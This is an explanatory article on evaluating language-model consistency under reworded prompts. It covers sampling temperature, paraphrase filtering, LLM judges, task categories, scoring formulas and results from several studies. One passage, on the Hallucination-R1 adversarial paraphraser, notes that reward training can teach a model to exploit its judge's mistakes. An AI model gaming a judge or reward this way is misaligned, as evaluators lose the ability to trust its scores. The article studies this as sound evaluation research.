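# Measuring the reliability of language models when prompts are reworded: output variance, factual grounding and diversity

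## What should stay the same when a prompt is reworded

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. The reply may change when someone rewords the prompt, or even when they send the identical prompt twice. Researchers usually discuss this as "consistency", but they don't agree on what the word covers. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys research from 2019 to 2025 and reports that some authors coin their own definitions, some of them contradictory, while others give none.

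Whether variation is a fault depends on the request. Here is a factual question in three wordings:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- Which city is Australia's capital?
- Name the city that is the capital of Australia.

And here is a creative request, also in three wordings:

- Tell me a story in five sentences about a boy and his dog.
- In five sentences, tell me a story about a boy and his dog.
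- I'd like a five-sentence story about a boy and his dog.

The question about Australia has one correct answer, Canberra, and rewording the question should not change it. If one wording produces "Canberra" and another "Sydney", the person who got "Sydney" has a false answer and may have no way of noticing. The story request has no correct answer, and someone who asks three times and reads about the same lost dog in the same forest gains nothing by asking again. Each story should still have five sentences and a boy with a dog, and none should be worse because of how the person phrased the request.

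### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw depends on the tokens already in the text, so one different token near the beginning can lead to a different answer.

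Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a worked example with three candidates to follow "The dog chased", Krishnamurthy obtains probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. Raising it to 2 takes square roots instead and gives about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The dog therefore chases a car about twice in a hundred draws at the low setting and 19 times at the high one.

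The name "temperature" comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. Models draw tokens at random because text made only of the most likely tokens is duller and less like human writing. Higher temperatures increase diversity but also produce more errors, inconsistencies and nonsense, a trade-off described in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026). They can also distort a test of consistency because, as Novikova and colleagues point out, they push a model into tokens it would normally avoid.

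At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) equates this with deterministic decoding, in which the same prompt always produces the same answer. On commercial services, the answer can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, these rounding differences can change which one scores higher.

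A *run* is one answer generated from one wording. *Output variance* is how much the answers, or their scores, differ across wordings and runs of the same question. Part of it is *wording variance*, which arises because new words in the prompt change the probabilities of everything that follows. The rest is *run-to-run noise*, which remains even when the prompt is identical.

### Paraphrases, entailment and judges

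A paraphrase here is a rewording that keeps the request exactly the same. A *paraphrase set* consists of the original question and its paraphrases. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" belong in the same set. "What is the largest city in Australia?" does not belong in it, despite the similar wording, because the question is different. "What is the capital of Australia, and why?" doesn't belong either, because it adds a request for an explanation.

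Entailment can be used to test whether two statements mean the same thing. One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. "The boy's dog is a terrier" entails "The boy has a dog", but not the reverse. Two statements that entail each other have the same meaning. Software can estimate whether one statement entails another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates to filter reworded questions, keeping only those that the software judged to entail the original and be entailed by it.

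They also have an LLM judge check each candidate. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives written instructions and returns a verdict, for example on whether two questions have the same meaning or whether an answer is correct. Whoever writes the instructions must decide what rule the judge applies. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an assistant's stored memory affects the variety of its answers, instructs its judge to treat two replies as equivalent if they share a core answer and differ only in wording, order, detail or added caveats. Replies count as different if the user "would actually act differently or learn something new". Judges, entailment programs and simple text-matching rules are all *scorers*, which decide whether an answer is correct or whether two answers mean the same.

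### Three targets

Answers to the question about Australia should obviously have low output variance, but variance should be considered alongside *factual grounding* and *functional diversity*. Factual grounding means that the claims in an answer are true, or that a supplied source supports them. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is grounded only in the second sense. Functional diversity means differences between answers that a user would find meaningful for the task, beyond different phrasing. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how many distinct answers models give to open requests, treats two answers as different if and only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

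None of the three guarantees another. Imagine four models, each of which receives the request "Name one Spanish-speaking country" in three wordings.

| Imagined model | Three answers | Do the answers agree? | Are they true? | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Mexico, Mexico, Mexico | Yes | All | None |
| Always wrong | Brazil, Brazil, Brazil | Yes | None | None |
| Changeable | Mexico, Brazil, Portugal | No | One of three | One usable answer |
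| Varied but sound | Mexico, Peru, Spain | No | All | Three usable answers |

The always-right model and the always-wrong one score the same if we measure only agreement, because the wrong model's "Brazil" is a *constant error*, meaning the same wrong answer under every wording. Counting distinct answers doesn't separate the changeable model from the one whose answers are varied but sound. In a fact check, "Mexico, Mexico, Mexico" and "Mexico, Peru, Spain" both get full marks, although only the second helps a person who wants more than one suggestion.

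The table also shows that output variance depends on what the scorer compares. The varied but sound model has no variance if the scorer records only "correct" or "incorrect", but every answer is different if it compares the countries. For this request, correctness is what should stay the same, so a tester who measured the country instead would report a fault where there is none. Novikova and colleagues note that a model can be consistent and factually wrong, and that lower consistency can help when a task calls for originality.

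### Paraphrased facts in 2021

Some real models resemble the always-wrong model. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill a blank in a sentence and are small by present standards. The paper gave later researchers a test set, ParaRel, and a way to score models on it. ParaRel holds 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. A model should give the same network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___".

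For each fact, they compared the model's predictions for every pair of patterns, n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n patterns, and calculated the share that matched. The best model, the large version of BERT, reached 61.1%, even though it could choose only from a list of plausible answers. It was correct on 48.1% of facts with the original pattern. Its *strict accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly under every wording tested, was 29.5%.

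Elazar and colleagues measured correctness separately because their definition of consistency does not require it. BERT named Microsoft instead of Yahoo as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings that they print. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. They also trained a smaller BERT to give matching predictions across wordings. When they left out the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training that accompanied this, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they kept it, both improved, to 64.0% and 47.4%.

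In the models as released, accuracy and consistency were correlated (0.67 to 0.82), so agreement across wordings is some evidence that an answer is right. It is much weaker evidence once a model has been trained to give the same answer across wordings.

These models are old and the task is narrow, but Faghih and colleagues still found conflicting answers in up to 47% of paraphrase sets from 13 newer models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) again found stable but inaccurate models in its multiple-choice tests.

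Elazar's team scored consistency only for relations with a single correct answer. They excluded "shares a border with" because Greece, for example, borders both Albania and Bulgaria. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) reused their data and kept this restriction. The restriction ensures that two different answers can't both be correct, but it leaves open what to expect when a request has many good answers.

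### Writing down what must not change

The first practical step, before any testing, is to write down for each task what must stay the same when the prompt is reworded and what may change. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and MIT (2026), offers a good starting list. It sorts tasks into eight categories and defines which kind of difference matters in each, and a small user study supports the distinctions. In the table below, the right-hand column follows the paper's categories, and the column beside it states what the task definitions imply.

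| Task | Example request | Must not change | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Phrasing only |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Correctness | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The set of options | Which option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The solution | The method |
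| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The goals and limits in the request | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The truth of each claim | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | The form requested | Plot, genre, point of view and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Any limits the asker sets | The viewpoint |

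The rows run roughly from answers that anyone can verify to answers that nobody can. Even the example in the top row, the largest Spanish-speaking country, has one correct answer only if the question specifies population (Mexico) or area (Argentina). A tester who misses this will record two correct answers as a contradiction.

In the lower rows of the table, the things to hold fixed are easier to overlook. Jain and colleagues print pairs of answers that count as functionally different, and several of these show what may vary and what must stay the same. One user asks for exactly one name for their son, because several options cause anxiety. "Kabir" and "Rohan" are equally acceptable replies, but a reply with both names would fail. Another user asks whether any major country has brought back the death penalty after banning it. One answer cites Pakistan and the other the United States. The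 example can change when the question is reworded, but the dates for a given country can't, and answering "yes" to one wording and "no" to another would be a contradiction.

A third pair of answers concerns a loose door knob with star-head screws and no screwdriver. One answer is to grip the screws with rusty pliers. The other is to wrap a rubber band around the base, with the caveat that this will not tighten the screws, which is what the user wanted to do. The strategies differ, but this variety is worth little unless someone also checks each answer against the request.

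Sorting tasks into the categories is manageable for people. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 200 prompts from three of their datasets and disagreed on 11, which they settled by discussion. Another six prompts fitted no category, mostly because they referred to a missing attachment or were not in English. Models did less well. The three commercial models matched the human labels on 82% to 86% of prompts, and the two open-weight models on 46% and 56%. Newer models may do better, but each prompt in a test suite needs labelling only once, and a person can do that.

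### A fact, a maths problem and a story

Jain and colleagues sampled answers to the question of which project won the 2014 Software System Award of the ACM, a computing society. One answer was Apache Hadoop and another was the Eclipse Project. Only one project can be right, so at least one of these answers is false. When this question is reworded, the project named must stay the same, but the phrasing may change. The Hadoop answer also includes a sentence about what the software does. Extra detail does not make an answer different, but any claim in it must still be true. A model may also answer one wording and decline another. Faghih and colleagues label "not attempted" separately from "correct" and "incorrect", so under their scheme a refusal counts as a change.

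If the maths problem is to find x in 2⁸ = 4ˣ, one solution rewrites 4ˣ as 2²ˣ and equates the exponents, so 8 = 2x and x = 4. Another takes logarithms of both sides to get 8 ln 2 = x ln 4. Since ln 4 = 2 ln 2, x is again 4. The method may change when the prompt is reworded, and a second method is useful to a student, but x must stay the same and every step must be valid. A scorer should also ignore differences in notation and treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number.

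An evaluation can easily require too much to stay the same. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a grading checklist for this problem, and the first item is whether the response rewrites the equation with a common base. A judge that followed the checklist literally would mark down the correct logarithm solution. It is also possible to require too little. The judge that compares methods assumes that both solutions reach the right answer, so the answer needs a separate check.

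For the story about the boy and his dog, every answer must be five sentences long, centre on the boy and the dog, and tell a coherent story. The plot, setting, genre and point of view can change, and should vary across several answers. Changing only the characters' names does not make a new story. Zhang and colleagues treat two retellings with an identical plot as equivalent even if every name is different.

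The two teams disagree about tone. Zhang and colleagues list it with style and length among surface differences of little use to a reader, while Jain and colleagues list it among the creative elements that set two pieces apart. The same plot told once as comedy and once as elegy is therefore one story under Zhang's stricter definition and two under Jain's looser one. Either choice is defensible. The stricter definition makes more sense for a children's author looking for plots, but tone may matter most to someone choosing a text to read aloud at a funeral. The choice has to be written in the note before anyone counts stories, because a tester who chooses afterwards can make the same answers look varied or repetitive.

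The note also limits how much a rewording may change the prompt. "Write a short story about a boy and a dog" drops the five-sentence requirement and no longer says that the dog belongs to the boy. A model that replies with three paragraphs about a stray has answered a different request.

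## Writing paraphrases that ask the same question

The shortened story prompt changed the request by dropping a requirement. A factual question can shift even when nothing is missing. Here are two wordings of the question about the ACM award:

- Which project won the 2014 Software System Award of the ACM?
- In 2014, which project received the ACM's award for software systems?

Suppose the ACM presents each year's award the following spring. Then "won the 2014 award" and "in 2014 received" refer to different awards, because the one received in 2014 is the 2013 award. A model with accurate information about both years correctly names a different project for each wording, but a scorer with one reference answer marks one of the replies wrong. If a model doesn't distinguish the two wordings and names the 2014 winner both times, it gets full marks. A safer paraphrase keeps the year attached to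 the award, such as "Which project did the ACM choose for its 2014 Software System Award?"

One faulty paraphrase can change the result for a whole set, because strict accuracy counts a question only if every answer is correct, and the *disagreement rate* is the share of paraphrase sets that receive at least two different labels. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, a set of eight has a 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% chance of containing at least one faulty paraphrase. Near-copies cause the opposite error. The wording barely changes, so the model will look more consistent than it is.

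### Questions, instructions and typing errors

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" change at least three different things.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The question | What is the capital of Australia? | Which city is Australia's capital? |
| The instruction or template around it | Answer the question below in one word. | Give a one-word reply to this question. |
| The surface | What is the capital of Australia? | Waht is the captial of Australia? |

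Faghih's team reworded only the question. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) mainly changed what surrounds the question, including the phrasing of the instructions, the labels on multiple-choice options, the white space and the worked examples before the question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) misspelled, split, merged and deleted words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, and added personas and emotional phrases. It also paraphrased questions in three ways, by replacing words, by restructuring sentences and with no set rule.

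These changes can have very different effects on the same model. In Romanou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 percentage points of accuracy to word-level noise but at most 0.4 to paraphrases. The amount of noise matters too, and their default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of being altered, which produces more errors than most people make when typing. In a programming test, some models copied the split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. That is a real failure, but it differs from misunderstanding a reworded question. A figure for wording variance therefore needs a note of what the tester changed and by how much.

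### A pipeline for building paraphrase sets

Faghih and colleagues start by having GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each question. Some of the rewriting prompts include a randomly chosen structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, swapping a word for a safe synonym or switching between a statement and a question. Others specify a formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive tone. All of them forbid changing the meaning, intent or sentiment.

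A filter then removes near-copies. It calculates

overlap = words that both texts share / words in the shorter text

and keeps only candidates that score below 0.8. "Which city is Australia's capital?" shares two of its five words with "What is the capital of Australia?" if "Australia's" counts as a different word from "Australia". Its overlap is 0.4, so it stays. "Name the city that is the capital of Australia" contains five of the original's six words. Its overlap is 0.83, so it goes, although it is a perfectly good paraphrase. The formula ignores word order, which means that "The capital of Australia is what?" scores 1. A paraphrase must therefore replace words as well as move them, and a short question with a long proper name has few words that can safely change. The faulty ACM question passes easily, at about 0.55, because the filter measures only shared words.

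One of two further checks on meaning uses GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. The model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the two questions could replace each other in the same context, carry the same assumptions and have the same answer. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which is a weakness because the misreading that produced a faulty paraphrase can also lead the model to approve it.

The other step is the two-way entailment check, which uses a separate model, bart-large-mnli, with a threshold of 0.75 in each direction. A one-way check could accept a paraphrase that drops a number from a maths problem. "The shop sells 12 pens a day" entails "The shop sells pens every day", but without the 12 the problem may be impossible to solve.

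Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 sampled pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school maths word problems).

These figures are high for single pairs, but a set of several paraphrases is more likely to contain an error. The GSM8K sets contained 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of those paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, about 47% of sets with eight paraphrases would include at least one faulty paraphrase. The true share is probably lower, because the faults are likely to cluster in questions that are harder to reword. Some faulty paraphrases also leave the answer unchanged.

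Faghih and colleagues tested whether such faults explain their findings by requiring a second judge to approve each GSM8K paraphrase. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. They recalculated the share of questions whose original wording received a different label from the most common one in its set. With GPT-5 as the second judge, this share changed little for Llama 3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%), but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

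They conclude that their results don't depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for the weaker models, which keep most of their instability under a stricter filter. It is less clear for the strongest models, whose instability falls by a third to a half. This drop is weak evidence, because it amounts to only about ten questions out of nearly a thousand and the sets also became smaller. But it is what one would expect if faulty paraphrases account for a larger share of the apparent errors in models that make few real ones.

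The size of the set also depended heavily on the second judge. GPT-5 reduced the average set from 8.4 paraphrases to 7.3, while GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 4.4. Anyone who builds a set this way should read a sample of both the accepted and the rejected paraphrases, because a strict judge may reject valid ones. Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds because real users' questions vary more than filtered paraphrases do. But faulty paraphrases raise the measurement, so it is a lower bound only if few of them pass the filter.

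### Same question or same answer?

Romanou and colleagues use a looser test. They count a changed prompt as equivalent if the expected correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. This test suits typing errors, such as "captial" for "capital", where it would be odd to ask whether the two spellings mean the same thing.

Checking that two questions have the same correct answer is too weak a test for paraphrases. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal parliament?" have the same answer, but they ask for different facts. If a model answers only one correctly, it may lack the other fact, and the tester would then record a gap in knowledge as sensitivity to wording.

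The looser test's one advantage is that it makes the tester look up the correct answer to the new wording, which would expose the faulty ACM paraphrase. A person who compares the two sentences without checking the award dates could easily approve it. It makes sense to apply both tests to factual questions. For the story about the boy and his dog, a tester has to compare each rewording with the written note of what must not change.

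Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the changed prompts they checked preserved the crucial information. They checked typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words, the four word-level changes they considered most likely to damage a question. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each change in each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in total, and found five failures. These occurred when the change affected a word or symbol essential to the question's logic, for instance by splitting "greater than" or deleting the "of" that related two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

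They assessed the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, separately. Three annotators rated the quality of each from 1 to 5, with some deliberately bad ones mixed in to check that the annotators used the whole scale. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This result should not be ranked against the 92% to 98% that Faghih's team obtained, because a 4 for quality is a weaker judgment than a "yes" to "do these ask the exact same thing?"

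### Which wordings to sample

Testers who want to know how a model will respond to its users need prompts worded as those users would word them. Most studies instead use paraphrases written by a model, because they are cheap to produce. Romanou and colleagues found that these paraphrases did little to lower most models' scores and occasionally raised those of open-weight models, though GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost up to 5.7 points. They suggest that the models may really be robust to paraphrasing, or that a model's rewriting may make questions easier by standardising the language or by producing the kind of text that models handle best.

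Their results can't separate these explanations. They mention earlier work in which human-written rewordings consistently lowered scores, but that work reworded instructions rather than questions, so it differs in more than who wrote the rewordings. A direct test would put human-written and model-written paraphrases of the same questions through the same filters and compare the results. For a product already in use, the best source of paraphrases is probably its own logs. Without logs, a tester can describe a need to several people ("you want to know which city is Australia's capital") and have each write the question they would type, though the description will influence their words.

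Testers choose adversarial paraphrases because they cause errors, so results on them estimate how badly a model can do under some wording of a question but give little information about how it usually does. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write such paraphrases, starting with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, and about 7,000 factual questions that another copy of it answered correctly. The paraphraser generates several rewordings of each question, and training makes it more likely to produce those that earn a higher reward than the others.

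Training has two stages. In the first, the reward for a paraphrase is

R₁ = E + D

where E is 1 if an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, finds the paraphrase equivalent to the original. D runs from 0 to 1 and ranks how much the paraphrase differs from the others in its group. If the judge rejects the paraphrase, the whole reward is 0. In the second stage, the other copy of Qwen2.5-3B answers the paraphrased question. The judge gives the answer a score F, which is 0 for a match with the reference answer, 1 for a near match (such as a broader category) and 2 for a mismatch. The reward is then

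R₂ = E + D + F if F > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The paraphraser therefore gets no credit for a faithful paraphrase that the model still answers correctly. Its instructions also suggest confusing styles, including double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the results don't show how the model would handle ordinary users' questions.

Yu and colleagues tested the result only on questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer in 40.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B and 9.9% for GPT-5. When each question had five paraphrases, at least one led to a wrong answer in 86.7% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B and 26.0% for GPT-5. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, GPT-5's figure would be 41%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

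The following table compares paraphrasers on TruthfulQA to examine how much of this is due to the training. All the paraphrasers received the same instructions, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions.

| Paraphraser | Judged equivalent | Error after one paraphrase | Error after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first stage only | 80.4% | 38.7% | 75.9% |
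| Qwen2.5-3B, both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 93.2% | 41.8% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no extra training | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Training clearly improved the small model at this task, and it outperformed an untrained model ten times its size. But DeepSeek-V3 did about as well with instructions alone, so a tester with access to a strong model may not need to train a paraphraser. DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether the paraphrases were equivalent, which may have inflated its own score of 97.7%.

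Training can also teach the paraphraser to exploit the judge's mistakes, because a paraphrase that subtly changes the question, and so the answer, earns a high reward whenever the judge misses the change. People who checked 100 of the TruthfulQA questions found 83% of single paraphrases equivalent, while the judge accepted 87.5% on the full set. Undetected changes of meaning could explain a good part of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate after one paraphrase on that dataset, but they can't plausibly explain the smaller models' rates of 40% or 50%. Yu and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless paraphrases overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity, so the errors are not simply a result of longer questions.

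They then used the paraphrases as training data, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to give the correct answer to adversarial rewordings of SimpleQuestions items. They tested it on up to eight new paraphrases per question. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases, strict accuracy rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while *any-wording accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording, fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model became more dependable on a somewhat smaller set of questions. Strict accuracy also rose from 6.1% to 10.6% on PopQA, which contributed no training questions. These comparisons are with the model before fine-tuning, so they don't establish that adversarial paraphrases work better as training data than ordinary ones.

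### How many wordings are enough

The number of wordings affects some measures by itself. Strict accuracy can only fall as wordings are added, and the chance of finding at least one error can only rise. An average over wordings has no such built-in direction, and Lior and colleagues give a recipe for deciding how many it needs:

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They use 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and a risk of 0.1.
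2. Define which changes to the prompt count as meaning-preserving.
3. Run a fairly cheap reference model on a large number of prompt variants. They use 100, and treat the average over all of them as the true value.
4. For each smaller number n, draw many random subsets of n variants and record how far each subset's average lies from the true value.
5. Pick the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of those distances is within the margin.
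6. Test every model on that many randomly chosen variants, and report the spread of scores along with the average.

The recipe is slightly stricter than the stated risk, because at the 95th percentile only 5% of subsets miss the margin.

A standard approximation gives an idea of the numbers involved. If a model's accuracy on the whole dataset has a standard deviation s from one wording to the next, the average over n random wordings has a standard error of about s/√n. It lies within 0.01 of the true average about 95% of the time if

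1.96 × s/√n ≤ 0.01, or n ≥ (196s)².

A standard deviation of one percentage point (s = 0.01) requires 4 wordings, two points requires 16 and four points requires 62. Doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the number of wordings needed, so no single number suits every case. Lior and colleagues found that the number required depended on both the model and the dataset. A smaller model can still help with planning, since in their tests the number that sufficed for Llama-3.1-8B was also enough for the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B.

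The recipe has two weak points. First, the subsets come from the same 100 variants that define the true value, so the distance must shrink to zero as n approaches 100, regardless of how the model performs on wordings outside the sample. An answer of 15 is therefore more believable than one of 90. Second, the definition applies the 0.01 margin to the variance as well as to the average. If accuracy has a standard deviation of four points, its variance is only 0.0016, and almost any estimate will fall within 0.01 of that. Measuring the spread therefore requires a tighter margin.

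A number worked out for one kind of rewording doesn't apply to another. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests how models analyse literature and language. It follows the recipe's general approach but rewords the questions themselves, whereas Lior and colleagues mostly varied the instructions and format. It used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model. Qwen3 14B wrote all but three of them. For two questions it repeatedly failed to produce a rewrite, so a fixed rule swapped the capitalised words on either side of "and". This swap usually preserves the meaning, but it would change a question that later referred to "the former".

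These calculations apply to the average over a dataset, where variation on individual questions partly cancels out. Finding the questions on which a model is unreliable takes more wordings. If a model fails on one in ten wordings of a question, testing eight wordings has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of producing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 wordings.

Filtering leaves some questions with more paraphrases than others. A question with three remaining paraphrases has fewer chances to fail than one with ten, and will look more stable for that reason alone. Drawing the same number of paraphrases for every question removes this bias, but questions with too few have to be left out.

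## Scoring agreement across paraphrases

After a scorer labels a model's answer to every wording of each question, the labels form a grid with one row per question and one column per wording. The grid below is for a hypothetical model and four questions, with only two possible labels.

| | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
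| Question 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Rewording changes the model's result on half the questions, but the changes on questions 2 and 3 go in opposite directions and cancel out. Every column, including the one for the original wordings, has two right answers out of four. A tester who reworded the whole benchmark would therefore get 50% each time and could easily conclude that wording makes no difference to this model.

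### Formulas for a labelled grid

Suppose each of N questions has n wordings, and wording 1 is the original. The label of the answer to wording j of question i is ℓᵢⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The most common label for question i is mᵢ, and pᵢ(ℓ) is the share of its answers that have label ℓ.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ₁ | 50% |
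| Average accuracy | (1/Nn) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ | 50% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | share of questions where mᵢ is "right" | 50% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions where ℓᵢ₁ ≠ mᵢ | 50% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | among questions with cᵢ₁ = 1, the share where mᵢ is not "right" | 50% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | among questions with cᵢ₁ = 0, the share where mᵢ is "right" | 50% |
| Disagreement rate | share of questions with at least two different labels | 50% |
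| Pairwise agreement | matching pairs / (n(n−1)/2), averaged over questions | 0.70 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ(ℓ) log₂ pᵢ(ℓ), averaged over questions | 0.49 bits |
| Strict accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ | 25% |
| Any-wording accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − Πⱼ (1 − cᵢⱼ)] | 75% |

The original answer to question 2 is right, but three of its five answers are wrong, so the majority label is "wrong" and the question counts as a mismatch. The five answers form ten pairs. One pair has two right answers and three have two wrong ones, so 4 of the 10 match and the score is 0.4. Question 3 also scores 0.4 and questions 1 and 4 score 1, so the mean is 0.7. Entropy is 0.97 bits for a 40/60 split and 0 for a unanimous row, so the mean across the four questions is 0.49 bits.

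The accuracy figures do not show changes that cancel out. The mismatch rate detects them, but it only compares the result under the original wording with the majority result. A question answered correctly under the original and two of four paraphrases counts as stable, even though the answers under the other two are wrong. The disagreement rate counts that question as unstable, but it treats one odd answer in ten the same as an even split. Pairwise agreement distinguishes these two cases. With ten wordings, it is 0.8 for a single odd answer and 0.44 for an even split.

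Flip rates can be based on very few questions. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, had a wrong-to-right flip rate of 100% on a set of maths problems that Faghih and colleagues used. It had answered 99.3% of 135 questions correctly in their original wording, so that rate is based on the one question it got wrong.

Agreement measures ignore whether a label is correct, so they also give questions 1 and 4 the same perfect score and can be used without an answer key. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) define a model's sensitivity as the entropy of its predicted categories over reworded instructions, and point out that a model which always predicts one category scores about zero. In their tests, low sensitivity and high accuracy did not always go together. When Llama 3 sorted questions by type, adding one worked example per category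 cut its sensitivity from 0.250 to 0.148, but its score for correct classifications fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.836.

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, use pairwise agreement, as Elazar's team did. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B gave the same answer in 72% and 70.8% of pairs when the instruction changed, though the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate. Nalbandyan and colleagues prefer a model that repeats the same wrong answer to an equally accurate one that varies, which is reasonable for debugging. But a user who can't check the answer may be worse off with the consistent model, since varying answers can reveal that something is wrong.

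With two labels there is a useful check on the arithmetic. A row that contains both labels counts towards any-wording accuracy but not towards strict accuracy, so

disagreement rate = any-wording accuracy − strict accuracy

as long as all three cover the same wordings. In the example, 75% − 25% = 50%.

Papers can also use the same name for slightly different quantities. Faghih and colleagues measure pairwise inconsistency as 1 − Σ pᵢ(ℓ)², which allows a wording to be paired with itself. This gives the example a score of 0.24 instead of 0.30. They also divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, so a 40/60 split scores about 0.49 with four paraphrases and 0.29 with ten. Such scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of paraphrases.

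### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues calculated most of these measures for 13 models: four from OpenAI, two Llama and seven Qwen. They sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. The models used deterministic decoding, so any change in output should come from the wording, apart from some run-to-run noise in OpenAI's commercial service.

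The figures for GPT-4.1, in percent, closely resemble the imagined grid:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
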